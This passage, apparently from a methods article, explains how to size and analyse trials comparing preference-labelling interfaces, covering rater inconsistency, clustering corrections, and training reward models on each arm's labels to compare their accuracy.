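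Each rater should also label a few pairs twice, some days apart. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found such a check in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing. Raters are less consistent than most projects assume. In one dataset analysed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the similar prompts they had rated. Repeated labels show how much of the difference between two screens comes from this inconsistency. They can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes both times, though. For example, a rater who sees only the tails may miss the allergy and choose the satay twice.

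### How many judgments a trial needs

Suppose raters detect 60% of planted faults on the baseline screen, and the team wants to be able to tell this from 75% on the new one. Two conventions set the size of the trial. At a 5% significance level, a trial of a useless aid reports a difference by luck one time in twenty. With 80% power, a trial of an aid that really has this effect detects it four times in five. The number of independent judgments per arm is then

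n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. An effect of this size is plausible, since in the climate experiment the majority of three raters found 60% of the problems without assistance and 77% with it. Smaller effects require far more judgments, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a gain like DxHF's, from 61.6% to 66.3%, a trial would need about 1,630 independent judgments per arm.

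Most evaluations don't reach that size. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed how researchers use human raters to evaluate long texts, and found a median sample of 170 and no paper that had calculated the sample size it needed. With 170 judgments split between two arms, a team could reliably detect a rise from 60% only if it reached about 79%.

Judgments by one person are also not independent, since a careful rater will be careful on most pairs. The usual correction multiplies n by

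1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one rater's judgments are. If each rater sees 10 planted faults and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and each arm needs 283 judgments from 29 raters. With 40 faults per rater the factor is 4.9, which means 730 judgments from 19 raters. At this ρ, no amount of extra labelling brings the number of raters below about 15.

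Correcting for clustered judgments can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *AMEL* (2026), which tests model judges, has 8,387 judgments clustered in 63 items and estimates that they carry as much information as about 870 independent ones. Clustering by item matters less in a trial where every arm labels the same pairs, because a hard pair lowers all the arms' scores alike. But an aid may help with some faults and not others, so 30 different conversations with planted faults are more informative than 3 that many people judge.

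Ignoring variation among raters can reverse a conclusion. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators scored the output of eight systems. A test over thousands of scores found a difference between the systems that chance would almost never produce (p < 10⁻¹⁶). When the analysis treated the three annotators as a sample of possible annotators, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.76), because the annotators disagreed about the systems more than the systems differed. An interface trial should account for chance differences among both raters and dialogues, as *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) does for 200 dialogues with five raters each.

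If one pair in five contains a planted fault of the kind that matters, 283 judgments of such faults take about 1,400 labels. At 12.5 minutes each, the earlier estimate for a pair with 12 shared turns printed once, the baseline arm alone would take nearly 300 hours. Planting faults in more pairs would shorten the trial, but raters would soon learn to expect one in every pair. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes a similar experiment that the researchers stopped because it took too much labelling. The experiment tested whether written criticisms help one person compare two answers, using the choices of five unaided people as the reference. Criticisms by people helped significantly, but the gains from criticisms by models were small and within the noise.

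### Training a reward model on each arm's labels

Teams collect preference labels to train models, so a second test is to train a reward model on each arm's labels and compare the results. This test can lead to a different conclusion from the first, because scattered mistakes and shared mistakes affect training differently.

In the example with 100 pairs, raters who see everything label 75% of context-dependent pairs correctly, so a reward model that fits their labels perfectly would pick the better conversation every time. Raters who see only the tails label 10% of these pairs correctly, and a model that fits their labels perfectly would pick the worse conversation every time. On ordinary pairs, most labels in both sets are correct, so both models would pick the better conversation. In this idealised case, label accuracies of 83% and 78% produce reward models that are right on 100% and 80%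 of pairs. Real models learn from limited data and generalise from one kind of pair to another, so only an experiment can show the actual gap.

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Take one base model and train a copy of it on each arm's labels, with identical settings and the full conversations as input. Repeat each run from several random starting points to see how much the results vary by luck.
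2. Train one more copy on the reference answers, which shows how well this model could do with good labels.
3. Test every copy on new pairs with reference answers, and report context-dependent and ordinary pairs separately. Some of the context-dependent pairs should come from real conversations, since a model might learn to recognise the style of planted faults.
4. Repeat the comparison with equal rater hours in place of equal numbers of labels.

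RankJudge is a precedent. Tang and colleagues sorted their pairs into three bands by difficulty, drew the same number from each, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each sample. The copy trained on the easiest band scored more than twice as high as the copy trained on the hardest band, where the human check had found most of the faulty labels. Faulty labels may not explain the whole gap, because hard pairs may also be harder to learn from. If all arms of a trial label the same pairs, differences in pair difficulty can't explain a gap between arms.

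If the trained model reads the two conversations together, the test set needs to include each pair in both orders. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that appeared to be 94.9% accurate when the preferred reply always came first. When each pair was shown in both orders, the evaluator chose the first reply both times in 75.8% of pairs. A reward model that scores each conversation separately cannot have this position bias.

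Some training methods try to correct for unreliable raters, which could make the comparison less clear. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), a different team from RankJudge's, trained an evaluator on about 11,000 pairs of conversations labelled by five language models. During training, the method estimates how often each judge is right when the first conversation is better and when the second is, so it can give less weight to a judge that favours one position. But it has no reference answers and infers reliability from the labels and its own predictions, so five raters who had all missed the same allergy would look reliable.

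The trained copies may also hardly differ, even when one screen gives clearly better labels, if neither arm's raters judge better than the base model. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, and only the best annotations improve them further.

Comparing the interfaces at equal rater hours favors the tails-only screen most, because its raters take 5 minutes per pair instead of 12.5 and so produce two and a half times as many labels for the same money. The extra labels help the model average out scattered mistakes on ordinary pairs, but on context-dependent pairs they add more copies of the same wrong answer.
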